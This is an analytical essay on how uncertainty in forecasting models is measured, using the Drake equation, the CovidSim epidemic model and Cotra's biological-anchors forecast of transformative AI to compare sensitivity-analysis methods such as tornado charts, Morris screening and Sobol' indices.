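With typical values, the Drake equation often gives hundreds or millions of detectable civilizations in our galaxy, which makes the absence of any sign of aliens puzzling. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody was. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the puzzle comes from multiplying single best guesses for the inputs.

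"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a toy model to show how point estimates can hide uncertainty. Nine factors each lie somewhere between 0 and 0.2, and their product is the chance that a given star has a civilisation. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means 100 civilisations on average and a 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ chance that there are none. If a simulation draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The average is still 100 civilisations, but much of it comes from the minority of draws in which most of the factors are high. The geometric mean is only about 6, so an unlucky draw easily gives less than one.

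For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues gave a range for each factor. For six of them, they used a distribution in which every order of magnitude in the range is equally likely. The variance of such a distribution is one-twelfth of the square of its width.

| Factor | Meaning | Range | Variance (squared orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R* | Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 | 0.33 |
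| f_p | Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 | 0.08 |
| n_e | Habitable planets per system | 0.1 to 1 | 0.08 |
| f_l | Fraction of those on which life starts | Extremely wide | About 850 |
| f_i | Fraction of those that develop intelligence | 0.001 to 1 | 0.75 |
| f_c | Fraction of those that are detectable | 0.01 to 1 | 0.33 |
| L | Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion | 5.3 |

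In the Drake equation, L is the length of time a civilization remains detectable. Its range of eight orders of magnitude would dominate almost any other calculation, but here it contributes less than 1% of the variance in the logarithm of the result, because the uncertainty about how often life starts is far larger. Life may need a rare chemical accident, and the chance of such an accident can fall exponentially with the size of the molecules involved. Sandberg and colleagues therefore gave the number of times life starts on a habitable planet a median of one and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

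The resulting average for N is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. The chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy is 52%, and the chance that it is alone in the observable universe is 38%. Uncertainty about the origin of life is enough by itself to make an empty galaxy unsurprising, since the chances are still 41% and 32% when every other factor is set to the most optimistic value in the literature.

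The 50 orders of magnitude are a judgement, so "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" also uses a method that relies less on personal judgement. It draws each factor at random from published estimates and multiplies the results, which gives a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Published estimates for the origin of life tend to be optimistic, but the paradox mostly disappears even when they are used.

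The width of that one factor matters more for the universe than for the galaxy. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, re-ran the calculation and got a 48% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 26% chance that we are alone in the universe. The galaxy figure barely changed from the original, but the universe figure fell by almost a third. Baak and Snoek attribute the difference to the flat tail of the original distribution. A likelier cause is that they entered the 50 as a spread in natural logarithms, which is only about 22 orders of magnitude. Doing so reproduces both of their figures.

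Baak and Snoek mainly argue that humanity's existence is evidence against models in which civilisations almost never arise, because those models make even one civilisation very unlikely. Excluding such models reduces their figures to 32% for the galaxy and 2.4% for the universe. They acknowledge that philosophers and statisticians dispute this use of the evidence, since nobody could have observed a universe without observers.

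New evidence about a forecast's output mostly changes the estimate of its most uncertain input. When Sandberg and colleagues took account of the absence of visible aliens, their median for f_l, the fraction of suitable planets where life appears, fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on how strong they assumed this evidence was. Their median for L, the length of time a civilisation remains detectable, fell by about half at most. They concluded that the absence of visible aliens is evidence that life is rare, but only weak evidence that civilisations destroy themselves.

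### When a wide input matters less

Correlation between inputs can narrow or widen the spread of the forecast date. Ku's full formula has an extra term for inputs that vary together, which for the waiting time subtracts twice the product of the two relative spreads and their correlation. Suppose a high requirement tends to go with fast growth, perhaps because a task that old methods handle very wastefully leaves more room for better algorithms. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation in the illustrative forecast falls from 8.4 years to 6.3. If a high requirement instead slows growth, because products disappoint and investors lose patience, the correlation is negative, and at −0.5 the standard deviation rises to 10.1 years. When the inputs are correlated, no single way of dividing the variance between them is correct, because part of it comes from the two varying together. Sandberg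 and colleagues tested two possible sources of correlation in the Drake equation, life spreading between planets and bursts of radiation that sterilise whole regions, and found that both changed the result only modestly.

Uncertainty in an input also stops mattering where the output no longer responds to that input. The fraction of planets with life, f_l, can't exceed 1, so it is close to 1 whether life would start on a typical planet ten times or ten billion times. If the median rate were 100 orders of magnitude higher, with the same enormous spread, f_l would be close to 1 in about 98% of draws and the uncertainty would hardly matter. Raising the median by 10 orders of magnitude, as Sandberg and colleagues tried, has little effect because the lower tail extends much further than that. Similarly, if spending in a compute forecast can't grow past some ceiling, all requirements above the ceiling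 lead to the same answer, that this route never reaches the goal.

The effect of uncertainty in R also depends on the period the question covers. The chance of the event within t years is the chance that R is less than g × t, so a question about the next five years depends only on the lowest requirements. In the illustrative forecast, compute grows by 2.8 orders of magnitude in five years, and the chance of reaching the threshold is about 1%. With tenfold annual growth, compute grows by five orders of magnitude, and the chance is about 4%. Neither number changes if the upper end of the range is 30 orders of magnitude instead of 20. Someone asking about the next five years can therefore ignore most arguments about Cotra's evolution hypothesis, except those about how much weight it takes from the hypotheses that need less compute.

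## Sensitivity analysis and what it measures

When a forecast has only two inputs, Ku's formula gives each one's share of the variance. A real model may have hundreds of inputs and no usable formula, so modellers use sensitivity analysis, running the model many times with different input values and working out the shares from the results. Uncertainty analysis, which should come first, measures only how widely the results spread.

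### Moving one input at a time

The simplest method starts with a best guess for every input. The modeller changes one input to a low value and then a high one, records how far the output shifts, and resets that input before changing the next. A tornado chart shows these shifts as horizontal bars, with the longest at the top.

In the illustrative forecast, T = R/g, the gap R is 12 ± 4 orders of magnitude, annual growth g is 0.556 ± 20%, and the wait T is 21.6 years. Moving the gap down and up by one standard deviation gives waits of 14.4 and 28.8 years, so its bar is 14.4 years long. The same change in growth gives waits of 27 and 18 years, a bar of 9 years. The bar lengths understate the gap's lead, because they divide 62 to 38 while their squares, which determine the variance shares, divide 72 to 28.

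The order of the bars also depends on how far the forecaster moves each input. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, describe tornado charts in medicine that move every assumption by a fixed amount. If the forecaster moves both inputs by 20%, the gap's bar shrinks to 8.6 years while growth's stays at 9, so growth moves to the top. This chart shows how the model responds to equal percentage changes, but not that the forecaster knows much less about the gap. Spider charts, which draw a line for each input, have the same fault. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, point out that these charts change all inputs by the same percentages, which is rarely realistic.

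No version of the method changes both inputs at once. The wait is 36 years with a large gap and slow growth, and 12 years with a small gap and fast growth. Both are outside the tornado chart's range of 14.4 to 28.8 years.

### How much of the input space it misses

Andrea Saltelli, for many years a researcher at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, has a geometric argument against changing one input at a time. The argument first appeared in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. If every input is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, two inputs make a square, three make a cube, and ten make a ten-dimensional hypercube. Each point is one combination of values. A modeller who starts at the centre and moves one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so all the tested points lie inside the largest sphere that fits in the box. The circle fills 79%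 of the square and the sphere 52% of the cube, but in ten dimensions the sphere fills only 0.25%. The method therefore leaves at least 99.75% of the combinations unexplored, and the true share is higher because it tests only a few lines through the sphere.

The argument is weaker than the figure suggests. If the inputs' effects simply add up, varying the inputs one at a time captures those effects fully, however many inputs there are, and Saltelli and colleagues accept that the method is adequate for linear models. The illustrative forecast is nearly additive, and with sensible ranges the tornado chart ranks its inputs correctly. The method can mislead when inputs interact, so that the effect of one depends on the value of another. Suppose an output is the product of two inputs that each run from −1 to 1. At the centre both are zero, so moving either one changes nothing and the tornado chart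 shows no effect, even though the output can be anything from −1 to 1.

Few modellers can be confident that their models are linear. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 papers from 19 subject areas, published between 2012 and 2017. They chose highly cited papers, assuming these would reflect good practice. They judged 61% of the models clearly nonlinear and only 7% clearly linear. Yet 34% of the papers varied one input at a time, while 41% used a global method, which varies all the inputs together across their ranges. The rest were unclear or had no sensitivity analysis.

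Kozlova and Yeomans found much worse practice in the literature on real options analysis, which puts a value on the freedom to delay or change an investment. Of 131 papers, 66% varied one input at a time and only four used a global method. The two surveys are not quite comparable, because Saltelli's team counted even a Monte Carlo simulation followed by a look at the scatterplots as global.

Ignorance is one reason analysts avoid global methods, which vary many inputs at once, but Saltelli and colleagues list others. A model is more likely to crash when many inputs change together (which makes global analysis a good way to find bugs), and a result is easier to explain when only one input has changed. An honest analysis may also produce a range too wide for whoever is paying for it. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) mention the "destructive honesty" of global methods as a reason for avoiding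 them in their guide to *sensobol*, a software package for global sensitivity analysis.

### Morris screening

In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed a method that changes one input at a time but explores the whole input space with relatively few model runs. The modeller picks a random starting point and changes each input in turn, in random order, without returning any of them to its starting value. With k inputs, this path takes k + 1 runs. Each step gives an elementary effect, which is the change in the output divided by the size of the step. The modeller repeats this from other starting points, typically 10 to 50 of them, and calculates the average and standard deviation of each input's elementary effects. A large average means that the input has a strong influence on the output, and a large standard deviation means that its effect varies across the input space.

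In the coarsest version of the illustrative forecast, each input takes two values, one standard deviation below its mean and one above. Raising the gap from 8 to 16 orders of magnitude adds 12 years to the wait if growth is fast (from 12 to 24) and 18 years if it is slow (from 18 to 36). The average effect is 15 years, with a standard deviation of 3. Slowing growth adds 6 years if the gap is small and 12 if it is large, so the average is 9 years and the standard deviation is again 3. If neither input's effect depended on the value of the other, both standard deviations would be zero.

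An input that sometimes raises the output and sometimes lowers it could have an average effect near zero and look unimportant. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, therefore averaged the sizes of the effects and ignored their signs. A large standard deviation of the effects can still come from either an interaction or a curved response to the input itself, and the method can't distinguish the two. It also doesn't give each input's share of the output variance. Its main use is to find the inputs that a modeller can safely ignore before using more computing time on the rest.

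### Sobol' indices

The mathematician Ilya Sobol' gave the standard definition of an input's share in 1993. If Y is the output and X is one of the inputs:

first-order index of X = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

The numerator of X's first-order index is the variance of the average output across all possible values of X, where each average is taken with X fixed and all the other inputs varying. In the illustrative forecast, with growth drawn from a lognormal distribution, the average wait is 15 years when the gap is 8 and 30 years when it is 16. Over the gap's whole distribution, these averages have a variance of 56 squared years, out of 78 for the forecast, so the gap's first-order index is 0.71. Learning the true gap would therefore reduce the forecast's variance by 71% on average. The index for growth is 0.26.

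Together they make 0.97. The missing 0.03 is the interaction, the extra variance that arises because a large gap matters more when growth is slow. The total-order index includes it:

total-order index of X = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X)] / Var(Y)

The total-order index of X is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if the forecaster knew everything except X. It equals the first-order index plus the contribution of every interaction that involves X, so the difference between the two indices measures how much of the variance comes from X's interactions with other inputs. The gap's total-order index is 0.74 and growth's is 0.29. They add up to more than 1 because the interaction between them counts towards both.

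| Method | Gap | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado bar, one standard deviation each way | 14.4 years | 9.0 years |
| Tornado bar, 20% each way | 8.6 years | 9.0 years |
| Morris average effect (standard deviation) | 15 years (3) | 9 years (3) |
| First-order Sobol' index | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Total-order Sobol' index | 0.74 | 0.29 |

An input with a high first-order index is worth researching if the aim is a narrower forecast. If an input's total-order index is near zero, the modeller can fix it at any plausible value with little effect on the forecast. A first-order index near zero is not enough to justify this. In the example of the product of two inputs, both first-order indices are zero and both total-order indices are 1, because knowing either input alone leaves the average output at zero.

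### Computing the indices

A model with ten inputs has 1,023 terms in its variance, counting every interaction, so modellers usually compute only the two indices for each input. Puy and colleagues describe the usual way to estimate them. The modeller draws two independent tables of random inputs, A and B, each with N rows. For each input, the modeller makes a hybrid table by copying A and replacing that input's column with the one from B. The model is then run on every row of every table.

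Suppose one row of A has a gap of 10 and growth of 0.5, which gives a wait of 20 years, and the same row of B has a gap of 15 and growth of 0.6, which gives a wait of 25 years. The hybrid for the gap takes 15 from B and 0.5 from A, and its wait is 30 years. It differs from A only in the gap, so the gap explains the change from 20 to 30 years. The total-order index is half the square of that difference, averaged over all the rows and divided by the total variance. The modeller compares the hybrid with B to get the first-order index. These two rows share only the gap, so if the gap matters a lot, their waits will tend to be long or short together. The first-order index is the covariance of the two waits over all the rows, divided by the total variance.

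With k inputs, this takes N × (k + 2) runs. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), an overview of methods for checking simulations, calls the amount of computation the main practical limitation. With N = 1,000 rows, the illustrative forecast needs 4,000 runs, which a laptop finishes instantly. A model with 940 inputs would need 942,000 runs at the same N.

The usual solution is an emulator, a statistical model that approximates the slow one after being trained on a limited number of its runs. In *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) compared the methods on a ten-input model of how materials bear loads. An emulator trained on 1,000 runs gave the same indices as a direct calculation with two million runs. One input caused about 70% of the variance by itself, and Morris screening identified the same input with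 44 runs.

An emulator can be wrong, and *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) describes how to calculate the indices from many plausible versions of it, which gives each index a margin of error. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need the hybrid tables. The method sorts one ordinary Monte Carlo sample by one input. Neighbouring runs then have almost the same value of that input, so their outputs will be similar if that input matters. Sorting the same sample again for each input gives all the first-order indices, so a forecaster who has already simulated dates needs no new runs.

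### The CovidSim study

CovidSim, a program from Imperial College London, simulates individuals meeting in homes, schools, universities and workplaces. The British government relied partly on CovidSim in March and April 2020, when it moved from letting the virus spread to suppressing it. Edeling, Crommelin and their colleagues published a sensitivity analysis of the program in 2021.

They counted 940 inputs, many of which, such as those for vaccination, had no role in the COVID-19 simulations. With advice from Imperial's team, they picked 60 to vary at some stage and cut these to 19 after trial runs. The 19 are therefore the most influential of the inputs that experts thought worth testing, and nobody has varied all 940. They gave each of the 19 a range, from data or expert opinion, and treated every value within it as equally likely. Their sampler started with a coarse grid and added detail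 only along inputs that turned out to matter, so 3,000 runs were enough for each scenario.

Both scenarios combined closing schools and universities, isolating cases, quarantining households and social distancing. The closures and distancing switched on and off as weekly intensive-care admissions crossed two thresholds. R0 is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune.

| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
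|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive-care cases that switch measures on / off | 60 / 15 | 400 / 300 |
| Average relative spread of the inputs | 20% | 20% |
| Relative spread of predicted deaths | 61% | 39% |
| Magnification | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Variance due to the top three inputs singly | about 50% | about 67% |
| Variance due to all 19 inputs singly | just under 80% | about 90% |

The top three inputs were the same in both scenarios. The latent period, the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, mattered most in the first weeks. After that, most of the variance came from how far social distancing reduced contacts and from the delay before cases began to isolate. Interactions made up the remaining 10 to 20%. The dominance here is milder than in the Drake equation, where one factor accounted for nearly all the variance.

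A threefold magnification is not alarming in itself, although it got attention because it seemed to show that the program was fragile. The measure divides the output's relative spread by the average relative spread of its inputs, so it tends to rise with the number of inputs. By this measure, the illustrative forecast magnifies its inputs' uncertainty about 1.5 times, while a plain product of 19 independent inputs, each with a 20% spread, would magnify it more than four times.

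It still made a large difference to the predictions. In the stricter scenario, Imperial's original report gave 8,700 deaths after 800 days. The average over the team's runs was almost double, and a few runs were five or six times higher. In the looser scenario, a single run with the original settings took about 600 days to reach 50,000 deaths, but with other plausible settings the program reached that number in under 200 days.

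Even this wide range did not contain the actual outcome. Britain's recorded deaths were far above the stricter scenario's predictions, and the looser scenario came closer but still did not match them. In both scenarios the epidemic took off too slowly, probably because the real one had started earlier than the report assumed. The report's main conclusion was that Britain would need several measures at once, and it did not claim to match the death count over the following months. But anyone who thought the 95% interval had a 95% chance of containing the truth would have been badly misled.

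### What the indices leave out

The team held R0 and the intensive-care thresholds constant within each scenario, so they could not account for any of the variance. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026), which uses language models to analyse simulations, did vary the transmission rate in a COVID-19 model. The transmission rate had the strongest influence on the peak of infections, more than twice that of the next input.

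Changing the width of an input's range also changes the shares. In the illustrative forecast, halving the gap's standard deviation to 2 orders of magnitude cuts its first-order index from 0.71 to 0.40 and raises growth's to 0.58. If nobody can measure the gap, its index mostly reflects the modeller's judgement about its range. Modellers can also shrink ranges to get a presentable result. An input with a high index can still have a low value of information, meaning that learning it would do little to improve anyone's decision.

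Even without interactions, correlated inputs can keep the first-order indices from adding up to 1. Suppose large gaps tend to go with fast growth, with a correlation of 0.5. Using Ku's approximation, learning the gap would remove 64% of the variance, but learning growth would remove only 1%, because fast growth shortens the wait but also implies a larger gap. The two first-order indices add up to only 0.66. Shapley effects, which come from a method for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, average over the order in which the forecaster learns the inputs. If the gap comes first, it removes 64% and growth removes the other 36%. If growth comes first, it removes 1% and the gap removes the other 99%. On average the gap gets 82% and growth 18%, which add up to 100%. This division meets a formal definition of fairness, but it is a convention, and a forecaster who can research only growth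 should still expect to gain almost nothing.

Variance is also a poor summary of a lopsided distribution. Suppose 95% of simulated dates scatter around 2035 with a standard deviation of five years, and the other 5% all fall in 2135. The late dates cause about 95% of the variance. An input that decides only whether a run falls in the late group would have an index near 0.95. The inputs that determine whether the date is nearer 2030 or 2040 would share the rest, so someone planning for the 2030s who relied on the index would study the wrong input.

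The delta index avoids the problem by measuring how much the whole distribution of the output changes, on average, when the modeller fixes one input. In Francom and Nachtsheim's test, switching to it moved the third most important input up to second. Taking logarithms of the output leaves the delta index unchanged but alters Sobol' indices. In the illustrative forecast, if the gap is lognormal too, the Sobol' indices for the logarithm of the wait are 0.73 and 0.27, and the interaction disappears because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference. But a delta index has no simple meaning like "share of the variance".

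No index of this kind can detect a mistake in the model's equations, since every run uses the same ones. Modellers can partly get round this by treating an assumption as another input and trying alternatives to it. In *Simulate, Reason, Decide*, replacing permanent immunity with immunity that wanes after 180 days raised the peak of infections by 22% and added 15,240 deaths. Assuming mostly severe cases instead of mostly mild ones raised the peak by only 8% but added 31,100 deaths. Which assumption matters more therefore depends on whether the question is about peak infections or deaths. But modellers can only try alternatives to assumptions that somebody has thought to question, and the CovidSim team named missing epidemiological processes as an uncertainty they had no means of varying.

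### Sensitivity auditing

In *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012), Saltelli and three co-authors proposed a broader check, sensitivity auditing, for models used in policy. It examines the whole process of building a model, including who wanted it and what they hoped to show. Its seven rules include asking whether the mathematics clarifies the issue or hides it, looking for unstated assumptions, and finding sensitive assumptions before critics do. Saltelli (2022), in *What can sensitivity analysis contribute to a sociology of quantification?*, also lists "Do the right sums", a check on whether the model answers the question that matters.

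One of the checks is for input ranges that someone has artificially widened or narrowed. Saltelli and colleagues cite an older definition of pseudo-science as work in which modellers must suppress the uncertainty in the inputs to get a definite output. Cotra's single values for the growth rates are candidates for this check, although nothing suggests that she chose them to make the dates look more precise. Auditors of CovidSim might have questioned the epidemic's starting date, which the 19 ranges did not cover.

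An audit lists doubts about a model but doesn't measure their size. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) concedes that not all the rules apply to every model. The 2012 paper also assumes that people outside the modelling team, including those with a stake in the decision, will take part, because they may know things the modellers don't. That is a lot to ask for a forecast one person built in a spreadsheet. If two auditors disagree about which hidden assumption matters most, they still have to build the alternative model and compare the results.

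## What went wrong in the brain-based forecast

Cotra's 2020 report gave a 10% chance that someone could afford to train transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten. Her overall median was 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to 2040 and put the chance by 2030 at about 15%. When Alexander returned to the forecast in February 2026, informed guesses ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra's original distribution gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the middle of those guesses.

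It was too early to grade the date itself, but not the growth rates behind it.

### The growth rates against the record

In 2025, John Crox checked a later model, by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, against Epoch AI's measurements of how AI had developed since 2020. Alexander applied the results to Cotra's forecast as well. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson both expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold.

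| Growth per year | Expected | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

(The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3.) Cotra came close on how fast companies would raise their spending and how fast computing would get cheaper, which is impressive given the level of AI spending in 2020. She ignored the lengthening of training runs, but that mattered less. Her largest error was on algorithmic progress, which ran at about 200% a year instead of the 30% she forecast. That error accounts for roughly three-quarters of the missing growth on a logarithmic scale.

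In the illustrative forecast, closing a gap of 12 orders of magnitude takes 21.6 years at 3.6-fold annual growth. At 10.7-fold annual growth, or 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, it takes 11.7 years. Correcting only the figure for algorithmic progress gives about 13 years.

| Gap (orders of magnitude) | Wait at 3.6-fold growth | Wait at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.4 years | 7.8 years |
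| 12 | 21.6 years | 11.7 years |
| 16 | 28.8 years | 15.5 years |

Correcting the growth rate moves the date by 9.9 years, while changing the gap by one standard deviation, or 4 orders of magnitude, moves it by only 7.2. A forecaster who kept the old growth rate would have to cut the requirement by 5.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 300,000, to get the same 11.7 years. The illustrative forecast used a relative spread of 20% for the growth rate, which put the recorded rate more than four standard deviations above the mean. With a spread of 43%, the recorded rate would have been two standard deviations above the mean. By the variance formula, growth would then have accounted for more than 60% of the uncertainty in the date, and the anchor for the rest.

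If anything, 3.6-fold a year overstates the growth Cotra assumed. At that rate, 12 orders of magnitude would take 21.6 years, which counted from 2020 gives about 2042, a decade before the date her model produced. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists the inputs Cotra used for the years after 2025. The price of compute halves every 2.5 years, spending on the largest run doubles every 2.5 years, and better algorithms halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years. Together these make effective compute grow 2.1-fold to 2.5-fold a year, so 12 orders of magnitude would take 31 to 37 years. The corrected figure of 11.7 years may be too short, because it assumes that 10.7-fold growth continues into the early 2030s.

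### One study of image classifiers

Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the other three main components of her model, and that many readers would want to change her numbers.

Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They trained leading open-source models from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and counted the FLOP it took. The 2019 model needed about 1/44 as many as AlexNet. Across the six models, the requirement halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Hernandez and Brown also pointed to commercial software for a standard kind of optimisation problem, whose solving time on fixed hardware halved every 13 months over two decades. An older survey of six fields suggested halving times from 13 to 36 months.

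Cotra then lowered her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. She reasoned that large groups of researchers could not work directly on a transformative model that did not yet exist, as they can on a narrow benchmark. Gains would have to spill over from other work, and such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. The argument was sensible, but it made her estimate less accurate. It caused only about a third of the algorithmic error, though, and the illustrative wait would still have been 18 years if she had kept the 16-month figure.

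The rest came from the choice of task. By 2019 AlexNet's level of performance was an easy target, and researchers had already found most of the simple savings. Alexander cites later research in which the measured speed of algorithmic progress differs about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grew with the size of the training run. A study of how little compute it takes to reproduce a 2012 result never reaches the scale at which newer methods outperform older ones.

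Whether hardware or software looks more important to progress in computer chess depends on the target. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra, compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 computer championship, with a modern engine, and Astral Codex Ten reproduces the result. Modern software would have let a team win in 1995 with about 50 times less compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of the necessary compute more than a thousandfold, so hardware looks far more important. But if the target is the standard of play in 2015, software looks far more important, because nobody could make the old programs that strong by giving them more compute. AlexNet resembles the 1995 target because it is also an old level of performance for newer software to match.

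The corrected rate is not settled either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates for language models, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months, or roughly three- to fourfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, uses a slightly different measure, the least compute that any model has used to reach a given level of capability, and estimates that this falls about 60-fold a year. At tenfold a year, Epoch AI's current guess, the illustrative wait would be under eight years. Some of these rates describe catching up with a known result. The same kind of measurement misled Cotra, although this time it gives the higher number.

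### Why the sensitivity check missed it

Cotra discussed which inputs mattered most and published a spreadsheet and a notebook that let readers change them. Alexander tried this in 2022. He gave more weight to the lifetime hypothesis and none to long horizons, cut the ceiling on AI spending from 1% of national output to 0.1%, slowed economic growth and hardware progress, and sped up algorithmic progress to a halving every 18 months. Together these changes moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065. He made them all at once, and some pushed the date later while others pushed it earlier, so the small shift is weak evidence about the effect of any single input, even though it made the model look robust.

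The model also limited how much algorithmic progress could matter. Cotra assumed that better algorithms could cut the requirement by only two to five orders of magnitude in total, depending on the hypothesis. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it would reach a limit of three orders of magnitude in a little over six years, and after that a faster rate would make no difference. With these limits, raw compute has to cover the remaining 7 to 10 orders of magnitude, and the illustrative wait is 13 to 18 years even at the recorded growth rates. So part of the problem was the model's structure, which a correct rate would not have fixed.

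A more systematic test also drew attention to the wrong input, spending. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on catastrophic risks that included 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model, keeping her distribution for the compute requirement, and the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. Spending was the largest cause, because the superforecasters expected it to double every 8.4 years and Cotra expected 2.5. Their forecast for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024, $35 million, was already too low in 2023. They expected algorithmic progress to halve the compute needed every 1.6 years, faster than Cotra did, but the question they answered was about AlexNet. Slowing that rate to allow for a harder task barely changed the output.

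*Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (Hobbhahn, 2022) came closer. Hobbhahn thought the report assumed algorithmic progress that was too slow, partly because transformers were improving faster than vision models and partly because Cotra had left out gains from specialised chips and their software. The complaint about single-valued growth inputs comes from the same post. Its adapted model gave a median of 2036.

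Even so, Hobbhahn's preferred halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years amounts to 54% to 70% a year, far below 200%. Other changes probably account for much of the shift to an earlier forecast. Hobbhahn assumed that a transformative model would need 30 times less compute per second than Cotra did, which lowers the requirement by about 2.7 orders of magnitude under her formula. By December 2023, Hobbhahn's median was 2030 or earlier.

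Alexander suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis with distributions for these inputs would have identified them as crucial. I doubt it, because the analyst would have had to choose the ranges from the evidence available in 2020.

Published estimates of the halving time for algorithmic progress ranged from 13 to 36 months at the time, and the true value was outside that range. If the illustrative forecast had sampled evenly from the range, algorithmic progress would have accounted for about 7% of its variance and the anchor for nearly all the rest.

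The blogger nostalgebraist objected instead that Cotra's model was an elaborate wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computing, would continue. If it does, someone eventually gets enough compute for even a wasteful method to work. Nostalgebraist added, almost as an aside, that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers and that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". This aside turned out to matter more than the main argument. Alexander thinks the objection about Moore's law was wrong, because hardware prices fell about as Cotra expected, but he agrees that a complicated model can depend on one or two inputs.

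### Models that added automated research

Davidson's 2023 model kept a compute requirement and added a feedback loop. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, his best guess is that training an AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, takes 10,000 times less compute than training one that can do all of them. As AI advances from the first level to the second, it does a growing share of the research that improves chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster. The Open Philanthropy summary of the full report gives a median of three years for crossing that gap.

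That is about 22-fold growth a year, so an extra order of magnitude in this final stretch takes nine months instead of the 1.8 years it takes at 3.6-fold growth. Adding the loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. Epoch AI's GATE model, from 2025, has the same basic design. It sets the requirement much as Cotra did, divides research into many tasks, and lets automation of those tasks feed back into progress. Both models still depend on the anchor, but errors in it shift the forecast less near the end.

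Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox changed two things. Faster growth alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. By Davidson's curve, that lowers the requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³², using the methods of 2022, and this change alone moved the date to 2032. The 2.5% estimate therefore mattered at least as much as growth in this model, although it is a guess that Crox found hard to support with data, while the growth figures come from measurement.

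### Good method, good luck or a respectable date

Most of the criticism in 2020 and 2021 was about the anchors, but Alexander finds that they did little damage to the forecast. Dropping every hypothesis except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the model's dates, because the highest and lowest hypotheses cancel out. Alexander says that either averaging over many anchors worked as intended or Cotra was lucky, and doesn't choose between the two.

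Crox's lower requirement is a rough check. Converted to 2020 methods at a tripling a year, it is about 2 × 10³³ FLOP, a little over one order of magnitude below Cotra's median for medium horizons. That is very close for a quantity she spread over 22 orders of magnitude. But the comparison depends on the 2.5% guess, and nobody yet knows the true requirement.

There is also reason to suspect luck, because averaging cancels errors only when they are at least partly independent, and hypotheses with 80% of the weight all use the same estimate of the brain's speed. If that estimate had been off by a factor of a hundred, they would all have moved together. Alexander also overstates his case when he suggests that the differences between horizons hardly matter next to a gap of 12 orders of magnitude. The short- and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is almost 13 years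 of growth at the expected rate and 7 years at the recorded one. Faster growth has made the choice of anchor matter less than it seemed to in 2020, however Cotra made hers.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten proposed a less flattering explanation, that social pressure had more or less settled the answer in advance. On this view, if Cotra had got algorithmic progress right, she would have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again, without intending to deceive anyone. The commenter noted that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as general opinion, and that she attributed it mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events. Yudkowsky had raised a similar suspicion, citing an old joke that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, which is close to the 32 years Cotra's model gave.

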